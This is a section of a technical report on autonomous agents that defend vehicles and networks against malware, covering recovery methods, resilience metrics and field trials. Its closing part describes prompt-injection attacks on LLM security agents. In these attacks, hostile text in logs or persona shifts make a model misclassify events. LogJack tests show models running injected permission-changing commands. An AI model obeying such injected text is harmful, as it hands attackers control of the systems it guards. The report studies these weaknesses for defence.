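When Somayaji and Forrest used pH on their own computers, its delays slowed small programs such as clocks while the user moved windows around. It could also delay the program that controlled the screen, which sometimes froze the whole session. An administrator could cancel a delay by hand, but an isolated vehicle would have nobody to do so. Large programs such as web browsers varied too much for pH to learn their normal behaviour, so it never delayed them. An attacker could provoke harmless but unusual behaviour in a program to make pH slow it down.

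Delays suit programs that can wait, such as mail servers. But a brake controller may have to respond within a few hundredths of a second, so even the delay caused by one anomaly could be dangerous.

### When the machine has to keep working

A car at speed needs its steering and brake controllers even if malware has infected them. If the agent disconnects the brake controller, it stops the malware from misusing the brakes but may leave the car unable to brake. Power equipment poses a similar problem. A protective relay disconnects a power line when it detects a short circuit. If the agent isolates a compromised relay, the line runs without that protection. If the agent shuts down the line instead, customers may lose electricity and neighbouring lines may become overloaded.

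Engineers can prepare for this with a degraded but safe mode, in which the system keeps its dangerous functions under control and gives up others. Many cars have a limp-home mode, which limits engine power after a fault but lets the driver reach a garage. A self-driving car might slow down and stop at the roadside using only basic steering and braking. A power station might hold a generator's output steady while staff switch to manual control.

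Sometimes a single component has a safe setting. The cooling fan in the Army laboratory's truck wastes power if it runs all the time, but the engine may overheat if it never runs. If the fan controller might be compromised, an agent could leave the fan on until it had reinstalled the controller's software.

A safe mode helps only if the malware cannot disable it, so it should use separate hardware or simple software that nobody can alter remotely. The agent must also be able to start it without using the compromised network. Kott would let the agent activate a fail-safe mode in exceptional cases, or even destroy itself if there were no other way to keep the system safe.

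What counts as safe also depends on the situation. A taxi can stop at the roadside, but a military truck under fire may need to keep moving, and an aircraft cannot stop in the air. An attacker who only wants to stop a vehicle might trigger its safe mode. Designers may therefore need several safe modes, with preset conditions for entering and leaving each.

### Four ways to restore service

Rollback returns files, or a whole machine, to an earlier saved state. It is quick and preserves most of the recent work, but it removes only malware that arrived after the agent saved that state. Suppose an agent saves a snapshot every hour, detects malware at 14:20 and finds a suspicious login at 11:40. The 14:00 snapshot may contain the malware, so the agent should return to the 11:00 snapshot and lose more than three hours of work. If the malware arrived during maintenance the week before, as in the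 NATO group's vehicle scenario, the 11:00 snapshot contains it too.

Reinstalling from a trusted image replaces the software with a copy whose origin the agent can verify, usually by checking the manufacturer's digital signature. This removes malware from the replaced software even if the agent never found it. But it may erase settings and data, and it does not remove malware from firmware, the software built into the hardware. The agent needs to keep the image where malware cannot change it. Kott suggests that an agent might also ask another agent for software, but would then have to check that the other agent was not spreading the infection.

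Reconfiguration lets the system work without a lost component. Another computer might take over the component's tasks, or a car with a faulty speed sensor might calculate its speed from satellite positioning data. This can restore service even when the agent has no clean copy of the software, but it requires spare capacity and a substitute that the same malware cannot compromise.

The agent also needs to repair the flaw that let the attacker in, or the attacker can return. It can do this by patching the program's code or, temporarily, by turning off the vulnerable feature. In CAGE 4, for example, a restoration takes five steps and a break-in that stops a service takes eight. If the flaw remained and the attacker kept returning, the service would work for at most 8 of every 13 steps, even if the agent started each restoration immediately.

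### Restoring in the right order

Ali and Fransen cite a sequence from research on resilient networks: defend, detect, remediate, recover, diagnose and refine. Against malware, however, some diagnosis has to come before recovery, because the agent needs to know which copies are clean and how the attacker got in. A careful restoration could go as follows.

1. Contain the intruder, so that malware on one machine cannot reinfect another that the agent has just cleaned.
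2. Copy the logs and suspicious memory before erasing anything, and use them to estimate when and how the intruder got in.
3. Choose a snapshot from before that time or a trusted image, and check it with software that the malware could not have altered.
4. Restore the lowest layer first. Malware in the firmware can reinfect the operating system, which can reinfect the programs that run on it.
5. Repair the flaw or turn off the vulnerable feature while the machine is still disconnected.
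6. Replace passwords and keys. If the agent did this before removing the malware, the malware could steal the new ones.
7. Restore the data, checking for files that contain malicious code or exploit a flaw in the program that opens them.
8. Test the machine, reconnect it in stages and watch for the original signs of attack.

Repairing the flaw matters even when the image is authentic. A signature shows who produced the software and that nobody has changed it since, but an old image may contain a flaw that the manufacturer has already fixed in a later version. The agent would remove the malware by reinstalling that image, but it would also restore the flaw that let the attacker in.

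An agent in a vehicle on the road cannot always follow the whole sequence. It may have to restore the brake controller while malware still runs elsewhere, and then isolate that controller from the rest of the network until the vehicle reaches a workshop.

### Testing recovery plans by simulation

When an agent has to restore several controllers, it must decide which to do first, since each may be out of use for a while and others may depend on it. It can compare plans by simulating each one many times, varying how long the steps take, which of them fail and what the malware does. Let *p* be the plan's true success rate in the simulator, and *p̂* the share of *n* independent runs in which it succeeds. A standard statistical result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the chance that the two differ by ε or more:

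*P*(|*p̂* − *p*| ≥ ε) ≤ 2*e*^(−2*n*ε²)

The agent needs 738 runs to establish, with at least 95% confidence, that a plan's measured success rate is within 5 percentage points of the true rate. If the plan restored braking within a minute in 705 of those runs, or 95.5%, the true rate would be above 90% at the same confidence level. With 100 runs, the margin would be nearly 14 percentage points.

An agent that compares ten plans and picks the best must also allow for the chance that one of them did well by luck. To keep the same confidence for all ten at once, it needs 1,199 simulated runs of each. At a hundredth of a second per run, that would take two minutes, which is reasonable for a parked vehicle but too slow for a moving one. Engineers could run the simulations in advance and store the best plan for each likely compromise.

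The guarantee covers only what happens in the simulator. If the simulator assumes that reinstalling a controller's software always removes the malware, no number of runs will reveal that malware can survive in the firmware.

### ClearView: repairing a program under attack

*Automatically Patching Errors in Deployed Software* (Perkins, Kim and colleagues, 2009) describes a 2008 test of whether software could repair a flaw in a running program during an attack. The system tested, ClearView, worked on compiled Windows programs without their source code.

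ClearView first observed a program in normal use and learned invariants, conditions that had always held at particular points, such as a certain array index never being negative. Monitors then checked for illegal jumps to other code and writes outside the proper area of memory. When a monitor detected either, it stopped the program before the attacker's code could run.

If the same failure recurred, ClearView looked for nearby invariants that the attack had violated. It then generated patches to enforce them, for example by changing a negative index to zero. It tried the patches in turn and discarded any that failed to stop the attack or crashed the program.

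DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, hired a team of eleven engineers to attack ClearView. They had its source code and its developers' analysis of its weaknesses. They targeted a small group of computers running Firefox 1.0.0, an early version of the web browser, and prepared ten exploits, each able to take over an unprotected copy.

ClearView blocked all ten attacks. It found successful patches for seven during the exercise, and for two more when its developers later changed its settings or gave it more examples to learn from. On average, it found a successful patch 4.9 minutes after the first attack, whereas software developers took 28 days to issue a security fix. The patched browser displayed the attackers' 57 test pages exactly as the original did. The attackers failed to make ClearView install a harmful patch, or any patch when there was no attack.

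Firefox's developers fixed a flaw in an image format extension by dropping support for the extension. ClearView's patch for the same flaw corrected one value, so the browser could still display the image.

The test was easier than real use in some ways. The researchers had ClearView learn only about parts of Firefox connected with known flaws, and the rules excluded attacks by compromised members of the group. The protection also made pages take three times as long to load. A successful patch required at least four attacks, and Firefox shut down in every attack that came before ClearView applied the patch. Those shutdowns are tolerable for a browser, but a car cannot shut down its brake software several times while an agent looks for a patch.

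### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA tested automatic patching on a larger scale in August 2016, in the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge. Seven computer systems attacked one another's network services and defended their own without human help. Over 96 rounds, the organisers supplied 82 services with deliberate flaws, and each system could replace its own copies with patched ones.

Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the scoring they helped to design. Each service earned the following in each round:

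score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if a patched service failed tests of its normal functions or used more than about 5% extra time or memory. Security was 2 if no rival attacked the service successfully and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 plus the share of rivals whose copies of the service the system attacked successfully.

Excluding points for attacking, a working service scored 2 points a round if it was safe and 1 if a rival had broken in. If a patch stopped the attack but halved the service's availability, the service still scored 1, so the patch brought no benefit. A service scored nothing in the round when a system replaced it, so patching before any attack lost 2 points and was worthwhile only if it prevented successful attacks in more than two later rounds.

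Rivals proved vulnerabilities in only 20 of the 82 services, so Price and colleagues conclude that systems would have scored higher by waiting for a successful attack before patching. One system replaced all but three of its services, and at least two teams badly slowed their own services with flawed replacements. TechBeacon reports that one system, Rubeus, fell to fourth place after a patch damaged the performance of the software it was defending.

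Monitoring the patched services did not always help. One system kept broken replacements in place, apparently because its team had removed the code that reacted to poor availability. Another restored the original program when availability fell, but sometimes discarded a good patch because an unrelated service had overloaded the processor. Mayhem, which DARPA (2016) confirmed as the top scorer, ranked first for availability but only sixth for security.

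The success of this cautious approach depended on the scoring, which still gave a compromised service half as much as a safe one. A compromised brake controller could kill someone, so an agent in a car should accept an interruption in service more readily than a contestant did.

### What AI systems can patch

DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) encouraged teams to use LLMs to find and fix flaws in real open-source software. In the final in August 2025, seven systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. According to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, they found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and patched 43. They also supplied 11 patches for genuine, previously unknown flaws. DARPA says a patch took 45 minutes on average and each successful task cost about $152.

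These totals combine the successes of all seven teams and leave out their faulty patches. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that the teams' patch accuracy ranged from 23% to 100%. The researchers also tried two simpler agents, both based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Human reviewers checked the patches that had passed every automatic test and rejected 37.7% of one agent's and 45.6% of the other's.

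Some of those patches left the cause of the flaw in place, for example by only limiting how many times an endless loop could repeat. Others blocked only one of several ways to reach the flaw. One image-processing patch stopped a crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges, an error the automatic tests did not detect.

An agent repairs far more software flaws when it can run the program and test its own patch. *Vul4Py* (Bui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems on 100 real flaws in Python software. The best agent, OpenHands, repaired 41. Its underlying model, Claude Sonnet 4, repaired only 4 when it had to write a patch without running anything. Across all six systems, 119 patches stopped the exploit, but 15 of them (about one in eight) failed the software's ordinary tests.

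Patches often fail to close the flaw. In *Why LLMs Fail* (2026), only 24.8% of patches were fully correct. The patches averaged 0.832 out of 1 for preserving the program's functions but 0.251 for security. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined software that itself uses an LLM and found that 11.3% to 24.8% of failed repairs, depending on the agent, closed the flaw but broke normal functions.

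Ordinary tests can miss this kind of damage. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a bug in the programming language PHP, whose range function crashed when given a number and an empty list. One possible patch rejects every mixture of numbers and other types. This stops the crash and passes all the older tests, but it also rejects a number combined with a digit stored as text, which PHP should accept. Only a test that PHP's developers wrote for their own fix revealed the error.

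The results from Bui and colleagues and from the two simpler agents come from 2025 models. Today's best models are much stronger and would probably repair more flaws. But Le and colleagues found that while newer models got better at stopping the known exploit, they did only slightly better on tests written by the software's developers. Stopping the original attack is therefore not enough reason to trust a built-in agent's patch.

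### From a patch to a running system

The recent experiments show much less about patching live systems without human review. The AIxCC systems sent their patches to a scoring system, and Bui and colleagues tested theirs on separate copies of the software. Frydman and colleagues left people to install their network fixes on a real network. ClearView and the Cyber Grand Challenge came closer to what a built-in agent would do, since both replaced or changed running software without human review. But ClearView protected a browser in a controlled exercise, and the Cyber Grand Challenge used services written for the contest.

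The AIxCC systems also had resources that few vehicles could match. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on LLMs. The systems had the source code and the time to rebuild a project to test a patch, which could take more than eight minutes. Even so, the systems that finished second and third stopped working partway through the final.

A vehicle usually carries only compiled programs, so its agent could more realistically turn off the vulnerable feature, filter the messages that exploit it, or make a small temporary change to the program, as ClearView did. The agent should keep the original program so that it can undo the change if it breaks something else. Engineers could write and test a permanent patch once the vehicle was back in contact.

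## Measuring how much the agent helps

An extra defence can leave a system worse off. Attackers may exploit it, and its response to an attack may disable critical software or interfere with other defences. Kott and Linkov therefore want engineers to measure resilience both with and without each defensive mechanism. A complete test of a built-in agent would run the same missions with the agent on and off, and with and without attacks. The runs with attacks would show how much the agent helps, and the others would show how much it hinders the mission when nothing is wrong.

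### Average functionality

The usual measure of resilience is a system's average functionality during an attacked mission, divided by its normal functionality:

*R* = (1 / (*F*_N × *T*)) × ∫ *F*(*t*) d*t*

Here *F*(*t*) is the functionality at time *t*, *F*_N is normal functionality and *T* is the length of the mission. The integral is the area under a graph of functionality over time, so researchers call this the area-under-the-curve measure. A score of 1 means the attack had no effect on the mission.

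Suppose a truck normally covers 60 km in an hour. Malware halves its speed for 15 minutes before the agent removes it, so the truck covers 52.5 km. Its score is 52.5/60, or 0.875.

In his 2022 talk, Kott outlined how to collect such scores. A vehicle would carry out a representative mission, such as 30 minutes of reconnaissance, while an automated attacker tried to disrupt it. Engineers would record the vehicle's functionality and repeat the mission perhaps ten times with random variations.

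Comparing ten runs with the agent to ten without would reliably detect only large effects. If scores typically vary by 10 percentage points from run to run, the difference would have to be about 9 points. Detecting a difference of 2 points would take about 200 runs of each kind, which is one reason to use a simulator.

Kott and Linkov suggest checks on the measure itself. Repeated tests of the same system should give similar scores, and so should tests on similar missions. Stronger defences should raise the score, and stronger attacks should lower it. If a supposedly stronger defence lowers the score, either the measure is faulty or the defence has introduced a new weakness.

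### Limits of the average

The truck would also have scored 0.875 if it had stopped completely for seven and a half minutes and driven normally the rest of the time. Under fire, stopping could be much worse than driving at half speed for twice as long. The score also depends on the length of the mission. On a two-hour mission with the same attack, the truck would have scored 0.94, although its defences worked no better.

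An agent may score well only because the attack was weak. Ligo, Kott and Linkov (2021), in *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent*, suggest replacing time on the horizontal axis with the attacker's cumulative effort, so that engineers can compare systems that have faced the same effort. There is no agreed unit of effort, though. Hours of work would be a poor choice because an AI model can now do in an hour what would take a person much longer.

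Functionality is also hard to define. If a mission needs one function in its first half and another in its second, the harm done by losing either depends on when the attack happens. Technical performance can be a poor measure of progress on the mission. Ligo and colleagues describe a simulated attack that halved a military system's performance but had no significant effect on the number of missions planned or flights flown.

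When a system has several objectives, its overall score depends on how engineers combine the scores for each one. Ellis and colleagues propose the root mean square, which is the square root of the average of the squared scores. If moving and communicating mattered equally, a vehicle that had a perfect radio but could not move would score 0.71, compared with 0.5 under an ordinary average, and a commander could not tell from either number that it was stuck.

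Average functionality can also miss theft altogether, because an intruder may copy a database without slowing anything down. Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, address this with a measure for computer networks that counts each successful attack on an important server. For a given period, the loss of resilience is

Δ*R* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ Σⱼ *N*ⱼ × cost(*i*, *j*)

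where *N*ⱼ is the number of successful attacks on server *j*, and cost(*i*, *j*) is the harm each one does to goal *i*. The goals are confidentiality, availability and integrity (keeping data correct), and the weights *w*ᵢ set their relative importance. Dividing by the largest possible loss puts different networks on one scale.

The choice of weights greatly affects the score. In the payroll system that Cadet and colleagues use as an example, an attack on the public web server does not expose confidential data. An organisation that put all its weight on confidentiality would therefore record no loss even if the attack stopped employees from submitting their hours. Two defenders' scores are comparable only if they use the same weights and costs.

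Cadet and colleagues also calculate the loss separately for successive parts of an attack, because a single total would hide the recovery and a value for every step would be too erratic to interpret. They found that periods of about a tenth of the run gave a clear picture. In their tests, RL agents that set up decoys and restored compromised machines promptly were more resilient than agents following simple rules. The tests used only CybORG, so the results have the same limits as other simulator scores.

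### The malware-bonware equation

Average functionality does not separate the strength of the attack from the strength of the defence. In *Mathematical Modeling of Cyber Resilience*, Kott, Weisman and Vandekerckhove (2023) try to separate the two with an equation for how functionality changes during an attack.

They assume that malware destroys a fixed share of the remaining functionality in each unit of time. If that share is *M*, the malware reduces functionality at the rate *MF*. Bonware restores a fixed share, *B*, of what is missing, so it increases functionality at the rate *B*(*F*_N − *F*). Together these give

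d*F*/d*t* = *B*(*F*_N − *F*) − *MF*

When a healthy system comes under attack, the malware has a lot to destroy and the bonware has nothing to repair, so functionality falls. As it falls, the damage slows and the repairs speed up, until the two rates are equal. Setting d*F*/d*t* to zero gives the level at which functionality settles:

*F*∞ = *F*_N × *B* / (*M* + *B*)

The lasting loss, as a share of normal functionality, is therefore *M*/(*M* + *B*). The paper's equation for this loss mistakenly has *F*∞ in the denominator instead of *F*_N. Dividing by *F*∞ would give *M*/*B*.

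If *M* and *B* stay constant, functionality approaches the final level exponentially:

*F*(*t*) = *F*∞ + (*F*(0) − *F*∞) × *e*^(−(*M* + *B*)*t*)

A stronger attack and a stronger defence both make the system settle sooner, but at different levels.

Kott and colleagues demonstrate the method on data they made up to resemble a typical incident. Functionality falls to 27% of normal after about 70 seconds and then recovers, so they fit one pair of values to the fall and another to the recovery.

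| | *M* (per second) | *B* (per second) | Level that functionality approaches | Time to close 63% of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 69.5 seconds | 0.025 | 0.005 | 17% of normal | 33 seconds |
| After 69.5 seconds | 0.005 | 0.088 | 95% of normal | 11 seconds |

In the first phase, the malware removes 2.5% of the remaining functionality every second and the bonware restores only 0.5% of what is missing. At these rates, functionality would eventually fall to 17%, but when it has fallen to 27%, the bonware begins to restore it faster than the malware removes it. Thirty seconds later, functionality is back to about 90%. It never returns fully to normal, because some malware remains active.

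Functionality averages about 58% over the first 100 seconds. A system that dropped to 58% immediately and stayed there would have the same average without recovering, but its fitted values would be different.

A real attack is less smooth because malware and bonware succeed at some moments and fail at others, so Kott and colleagues also built a version of the model that includes randomness. The average of thousands of its runs closely follows the smooth curve, but individual runs vary, and a vehicle on a mission gets only one run.

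Engineers may also struggle to estimate *M* and *B* from test data. When *M* and *B* are constant, the final level depends only on their ratio and the speed of approach depends only on their sum, so the data must show both the level and the speed clearly. The problem is worse if the values change during the attack. Weisman, Kott and Vandekerckhove (2023), in *Piecewise Linear and Stochastic Models for the Analysis of Cyber Resilience*, generated ten artificial runs from known values, then tried to recover them. The fitted curve followed the data well, but the estimate of how quickly the bonware was gaining strength was more than 100 times too high. A buyer who compared two agents by their fitted *B* could easily choose the wrong one.

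### Adding the harm an agent does

The equation assumes that bonware can only help. Kott and colleagues require *B* to be zero or more and include no term for damage that bonware causes. Yet Kott and Linkov had already warned that a defensive response could break the computer it was meant to protect.

An extra term can represent this risk. It is not part of the published model, and the numbers that follow are only illustrations. Let *H* be the share of remaining functionality that the agent destroys by mistake in each unit of time, for example by restarting healthy controllers after false alarms. Then

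d*F*/d*t* = *B*(*F*_N − *F*) − (*M* + *H*)*F*

and functionality settles at

*F*∞ = *F*_N × *B* / (*M* + *H* + *B*)

During an attack, *H* has the same effect as stronger malware. But *H* remains after the attack ends, so the system settles at *F*_N × *B*/(*H* + *B*), which is below normal.

Suppose a vehicle faces malware with *M* = 0.005. Without an agent, the vehicle's physical features give it *B* = 0.005. An agent raises *B* to 0.088 but may also do harm.

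| | No agent | Agent that does no harm | Agent with *H* = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under attack | 50% | 95% | 90% |
| No attack | 100% | 100% | 95% |

The harmful agent still looks excellent in a test made up only of attacks, where it raises functionality from 50% to 90%. In ordinary use, it lowers functionality by about 5%. By the threshold formula used for a single action, the vehicle is better off with this agent only if it is under attack more than about 12% of the time. If *H* were ten times smaller, the threshold would be about 1.3%.

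In the Army experiment, replacing the fan controller's software took 20 seconds, so *B* is about 1/20, or 0.05 per second. If there were six false alarms an hour, about what the best detector in the CAN tests would produce, *H* would be about 0.0017 per second. The controller would then be out of use about 3% of the time, which is probably acceptable for a fan but not for brakes. The equation also treats all damage as repairable, so it cannot represent a crash.

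### The Army's simulated truck

The Army Research Laboratory built its test bed to supply data for the equation. The test bed connects real Toyota vehicle controllers to a truck simulated in Unity, software for making video games. An automated driver steers the truck over a 151 km course with flat roads, hills and off-road stretches. When the driver presses the accelerator, the command passes through the real controllers, so an attack on them changes how the truck drives.

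Ellis and colleagues used the test bed for the cooling-fan attack. They simulated the malware and bonware, and also the fan controller, because the Toyota equipment does not include one. They compared two runs under attack with one run without an attack, and measured functionality by fuel efficiency.

| | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Start of attack | 283 seconds | 619 seconds |
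| Estimated start of recovery | 408 seconds | 774 seconds |
| Fuel efficiency lost while the attack had an effect | 10.76% | 11.42% |
| Fitted *M* | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Fitted *B* | 0.048 | 0.046 |

The fitted values are almost the same even though the attacks came at different times, which is a first sign that the measure is repeatable. Two runs with one attack on one simulated vehicle are not enough to establish that.

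The experiment also did not measure how much the bonware helped, because there was no run in which the malware attacked with the bonware off. The equation cannot replace that run. With *M* = 0.008 and no bonware, it predicts that fuel efficiency would fall to 4% of normal within 400 seconds and continue towards zero. But a real fan that was stuck on would take only a limited amount of power, so fuel efficiency would drop and then level off.

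Even a good estimate of *B* would not measure the software agent alone, because bonware includes physical features, such as a cooling system that resists overheating when malware falsifies the temperature readings. A sturdy truck with a poor agent might therefore have a higher *B* than a delicate one with a good agent. Kott listed this confusion of physical robustness with cyber resilience among the project's lessons. Another lesson was that small changes in a test can greatly alter the result. For instance, an attack may do far more harm on a route with steeper hills, and a simulator that did not model fuel consumption would have missed most of the damage from the stuck fan.

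The team then ran repeated, systematic experiments with the simulated truck, which again had both an autonomous defence and its own physical resilience. *Quantitative Measurement of Cyber Resilience* (2023) concludes that quantities taken from the model can be useful measures of resilience. Ellis and colleagues planned to check the simulator by repeating their tests on a real military vehicle.

### A trial on a real vehicle

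Researchers in Norway have put an agent on a real military vehicle, the Milrem THeMIS (Madsen, Grov and colleagues, 2024, *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles*). Ukraine has used this unmanned tracked vehicle to evacuate casualties and clear routes. The agent's task was to get the vehicle to its destination in time.

In the simpler of two versions, the attacker could switch the emergency brake, the generator or the high-voltage system on or off. The agent could switch components back or do nothing. It earned points for keeping the vehicle moving and lost 10 for interfering while the vehicle was driving normally. The harder version added more attacks, including corrupting the vehicle's heading and planned path.

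The researchers trained agents in a very simple simulator, then tried them in the vehicle's own simulator and finally connected them to the vehicle. The table shows results from the first simulator, where the vehicle had to advance 800 steps within a limit of 1,800. Attacks occurred at about 10% of steps. Q-learning stores a value for every combination of state and action, while a deep Q-network (DQN) estimates those values with a neural network.

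| Version and method | Average steps used | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler, Q-learning | 1,610 | 26 seconds |
| Simpler, DQN | 1,587 | 23 minutes |
| Harder, Q-learning | 1,760 | 29 seconds |
| Harder, DQN | 1,742 | 24 minutes |

The vehicle took about twice as long as it would have without interruptions, and in the harder version it used nearly all the time allowed. Each average covers only three runs. Training required few resources, but the agents had only a few states and actions to learn.

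The researchers tested the agent on the vehicle for two days and spent most of the first debugging. The agent's commands reached the vehicle and changed the right settings, so a policy trained in a simple simulator can control real equipment. But the vehicle kept accelerating and braking abruptly as attacks and responses alternated. This would have been rough on a casualty on board, and the agent's reward did not take that into account. The vehicle's tracks also responded to commands with a delay that the simulator had not reproduced.

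Madsen and colleagues did not measure how often the real vehicle completed its mission or compare the agents on that vehicle. They also assumed that something else had already detected each attack. That makes the task much easier, because an agent that knows which setting an attacker has changed can change it back. In the simpler version, a fixed rule could have done this without any training. In simulation, the researchers compared their agents with random actions, which are much easier to beat than a fixed rule. The trial shows that an agent can act on a real vehicle, but not that it can tell when to act or that learning gives it an advantage.

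### The NATO exercise

The 2022 NATO exercise in Estonia compared teams with and without an agent. *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise* (Blakely, Billings and colleagues, 2023) describes how six teams defended their networks while trying to disrupt each other's. The organisers chose half the teams at random to receive the AICA prototype. Each team also had to monitor a simulated power micro-grid, a small local electricity system that supplied its network.

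Argonne National Laboratory, which developed the prototype, says the setting was an imaginary military base where critical systems could go offline if the power failed for more than 10 minutes. The teams worked remotely from several countries and had not seen the networks or the scenario beforehand. All six kept their grids running.

That result cannot show whether the prototype helped, because the teams without it also succeeded. The researchers also measured each network's total uptime and asked the teams for their own assessments. But with only three teams in each group, even a perfect result would have been weak evidence. If the prototype had no effect, the three teams that had it would still take the top three places by chance one time in 20. Because the teams attacked each other, a skilled team could have lowered its rivals' uptime as well as raised its own. The teams knew whether they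 had the prototype, so their expectations may have influenced their assessments.

Random assignment was still a strength, because it prevented the most capable or enthusiastic teams from choosing the prototype for themselves. But the exercise tested the prototype as an adviser, not as an autonomous defender. Blakely and colleagues found that its automated responses and its interaction with operators needed more work. These findings don't show how the agent would perform on a vehicle with no operator.

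*Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning* reports a larger comparison from another exercise, at the earlier stage of planning. Seventeen expert teams received the same scenario and orders, and the researchers compared their plans with an AI agent's. The plans covered which systems to protect first and how to allocate people and equipment. The AI could greatly speed up planning, but the study concludes that people still need to work with it in complex situations. Good plans are useful to a built-in agent, but the AI in this study did not have to carry any out against an attacker.

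### The British government's tests

The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes weekly in-person sessions in 2026 that tested frontier AI models, the most capable available, on the government's own software. Staff from nine public organisations used the models to search published government code for security flaws, with help from specialists at AISI and the NCSC.

Over a month, the teams recorded 407 findings and spent £13,000 on model use, or about £32 per finding. Some were critical, and one would have let an outsider run code on a government project's build system by posting a specially written comment. The organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

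These are useful results from real systems, but the cost does not include the time people spent checking the findings. The total number of flaws also includes some that the organisations already knew about and had protected against. One team passed each project through six AI stages that tested one another's conclusions, and a person still checked every line and dealt with the false alarms. The UK Government reports that the models flagged possible flaws much faster than people could check them. An isolated agent would have nobody to check its findings.

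The tests had no comparison group. Measuring how much the models added would have required another team to search the same code for the same time with ordinary tools. The tests also concerned security more than resilience, because they removed flaws before anyone had exploited them. No model had to notice an intruder, contain one or keep a service running during an attack. The government plans a second phase with more departments and code that is not public. This will extend the search for flaws but will not test autonomous defence of a live system.

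## Attacks on the defending agent

Most of the defending agents tested so far were not attacked themselves. In CAGE 4 and on the 37-machine network, the attackers targeted computers and services, not the agent. A deployed agent would lack this advantage, because real attackers have good reason to write malware that attacks the agent first.

A built-in agent shares hardware, software and privileges with the system it defends. This lets it respond quickly, but it also means that an attacker who controls the host may be able to blind the agent, stop it or take it over. A captured agent would be very useful to an attacker because it has administrator rights and other agents accept its credentials. In the Release 2.0 design, its world model may also list the system's known vulnerabilities, its security barriers and the layout of the network of friendly agents.

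### Disabling the agent

Malware with administrator rights can shut down an agent that runs as an ordinary program. It can also use up the memory or processor time the agent needs, or cut the agent off from its sensors and controls while leaving it running.

The malware-bonware equation gives an idea of how much functionality a vehicle would lose if its agent were disabled. In the earlier illustration, an agent that did no harm kept an attacked vehicle at about 95% of normal functionality, and the same vehicle without an agent settled at 50%. If malware disabled the agent, functionality would fall to about two-thirds of normal within 100 seconds and continue towards 50%, and the vehicle would have no means of recovering.

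Release 2.0 requires the agent to be "resistant to compromise" but sets no test or target for this. The ClearView exercise, which had the most determined attackers of any test described so far, doesn't provide a figure either, because its rules excluded attacks by compromised members of the protected group. For LLM-based agents, tests of prompt injection provide some relevant measurements.

### False observations and poisoned experience

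An attacker who cannot stop the agent may be able to mislead it, for example by silencing its sensors. In the earlier Bayesian example, one quiet minute lowered the probability of compromise only from 29% to 27%. But if the agent treated every quiet minute as fresh evidence, malware that suppressed the reports for 39 minutes would bring the estimate back to the original 1%.

If malware might control the sensor, the defending agent should assume that a compromised system would be quiet at least as often as a healthy one. An agent that assumes it would be quiet less often will mistakenly treat silence as reassuring. The drawback of the safer assumption is that the agent will stay suspicious for longer when a sensor breaks for ordinary reasons.

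An attacker can also mislead an agent that learns during a mission by manipulating the experience it learns from. AGENTX, the NATO group's teaching example, earns more reward as the ratio of attacks on decoys to attacks on real servers rises. An intruder could launch 1,000 trivial attacks on the decoys and one serious attack on a real server. The ratio would be 1,000, so the agent would learn that its arrangement of decoys was excellent even though the intruder had taken control of the server.

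Designers can limit how far bad experience changes the agent. Martinez and colleagues cap their LLM's bonuses so that its advice can add no more than 1 point over a 100-step run. Their program also rejects advice outside a fixed list of actions, and old advice expires. A hostile LLM could still sway the agent's choice between two actions of nearly equal value, and the researchers did not test one. The cap applies only to the advice, so it would not protect the agent from false observations or from a false reward calculated by the simulator.

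### Instructions hidden in logs

An LLM receives its instructions and its evidence as text, and may mistake one for the other. In *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call this failure "instruction boundary collapse" and identify it as the main mechanism behind prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material the model will read.

Defending agents are unusually exposed to prompt injection because they read security logs, which record what attackers do. A web server may log the text of a hostile request even when the request fails. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) points out that an attacker can therefore write part of the model's input without first breaking into anything. In its experiments on LLM security analysts, direct orders to ignore earlier instructions did not work. Getting the model to adopt a different persona was the most effective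 way to make it misclassify an event. Summaries were much easier to corrupt than classifications or recommended remedies.

*LogJack* (2026) tested agents that read cloud logs to debug software and could run commands. The researchers counted a hijack only when the first dangerous command exactly matched the injected one. Attacks succeeded much less often in the passive condition, but Llama 3.3 70B still ran the injected command in 30% of trials, while the other models' rates were near zero. In all five trials of one attack, Devstral 2 123B ran a command that changed account permissions and explained that the logs documented the solution. Another model recognised the attack but removed the decoy part of the command and ran the rest.

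Llama 3.3 70B is also the model that held the attacker to about 1% of steps in the Cyberwheel simulator. That result is little evidence of whether it would obey instructions in a log entry that the attacker had written. In Cyberwheel, the model could only set up a decoy, isolate a computer or do nothing. An injected command to change permissions would therefore have had no effect, but an injected suggestion to isolate a healthy server might have worked.

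Prompt injection can also silence an agent or distort its view of the system. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested LLMs on industrial documents in tasks such as procurement, customs classification and predictive maintenance (working out when equipment will need repair). Of 3,000 injection attempts, 1,953 (65.1%) succeeded.

| Aim of the injected text | Success rate, depending on the task | What the same result could do to a defending agent |
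|---|---|---|
| Falsify the model's output | 74% to 97% | Make it report a compromised component as healthy, or the reverse |
| Break the required output format | 61% to 71% | Stop its software from reading the model's decision |
| Extract information | 61% to 71% | Reveal what it knows about the system |

The 97% was for predictive maintenance, the task most like judging the condition of a vehicle. The format attacks matter because an unreadable reply can stop an agent from acting. When Castro and colleagues' software could not interpret an LLM's reply, the agent did nothing for that step. If an attacker could spoil replies at the measured rate, such an agent would act in only about one step in three.

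None of these three studies tested a built-in agent defending a live system, so their rates are not forecasts for one. The rates also differed so much between models that an average is of little use to an owner, who needs to test the particular model, instructions and tools the agent will use.

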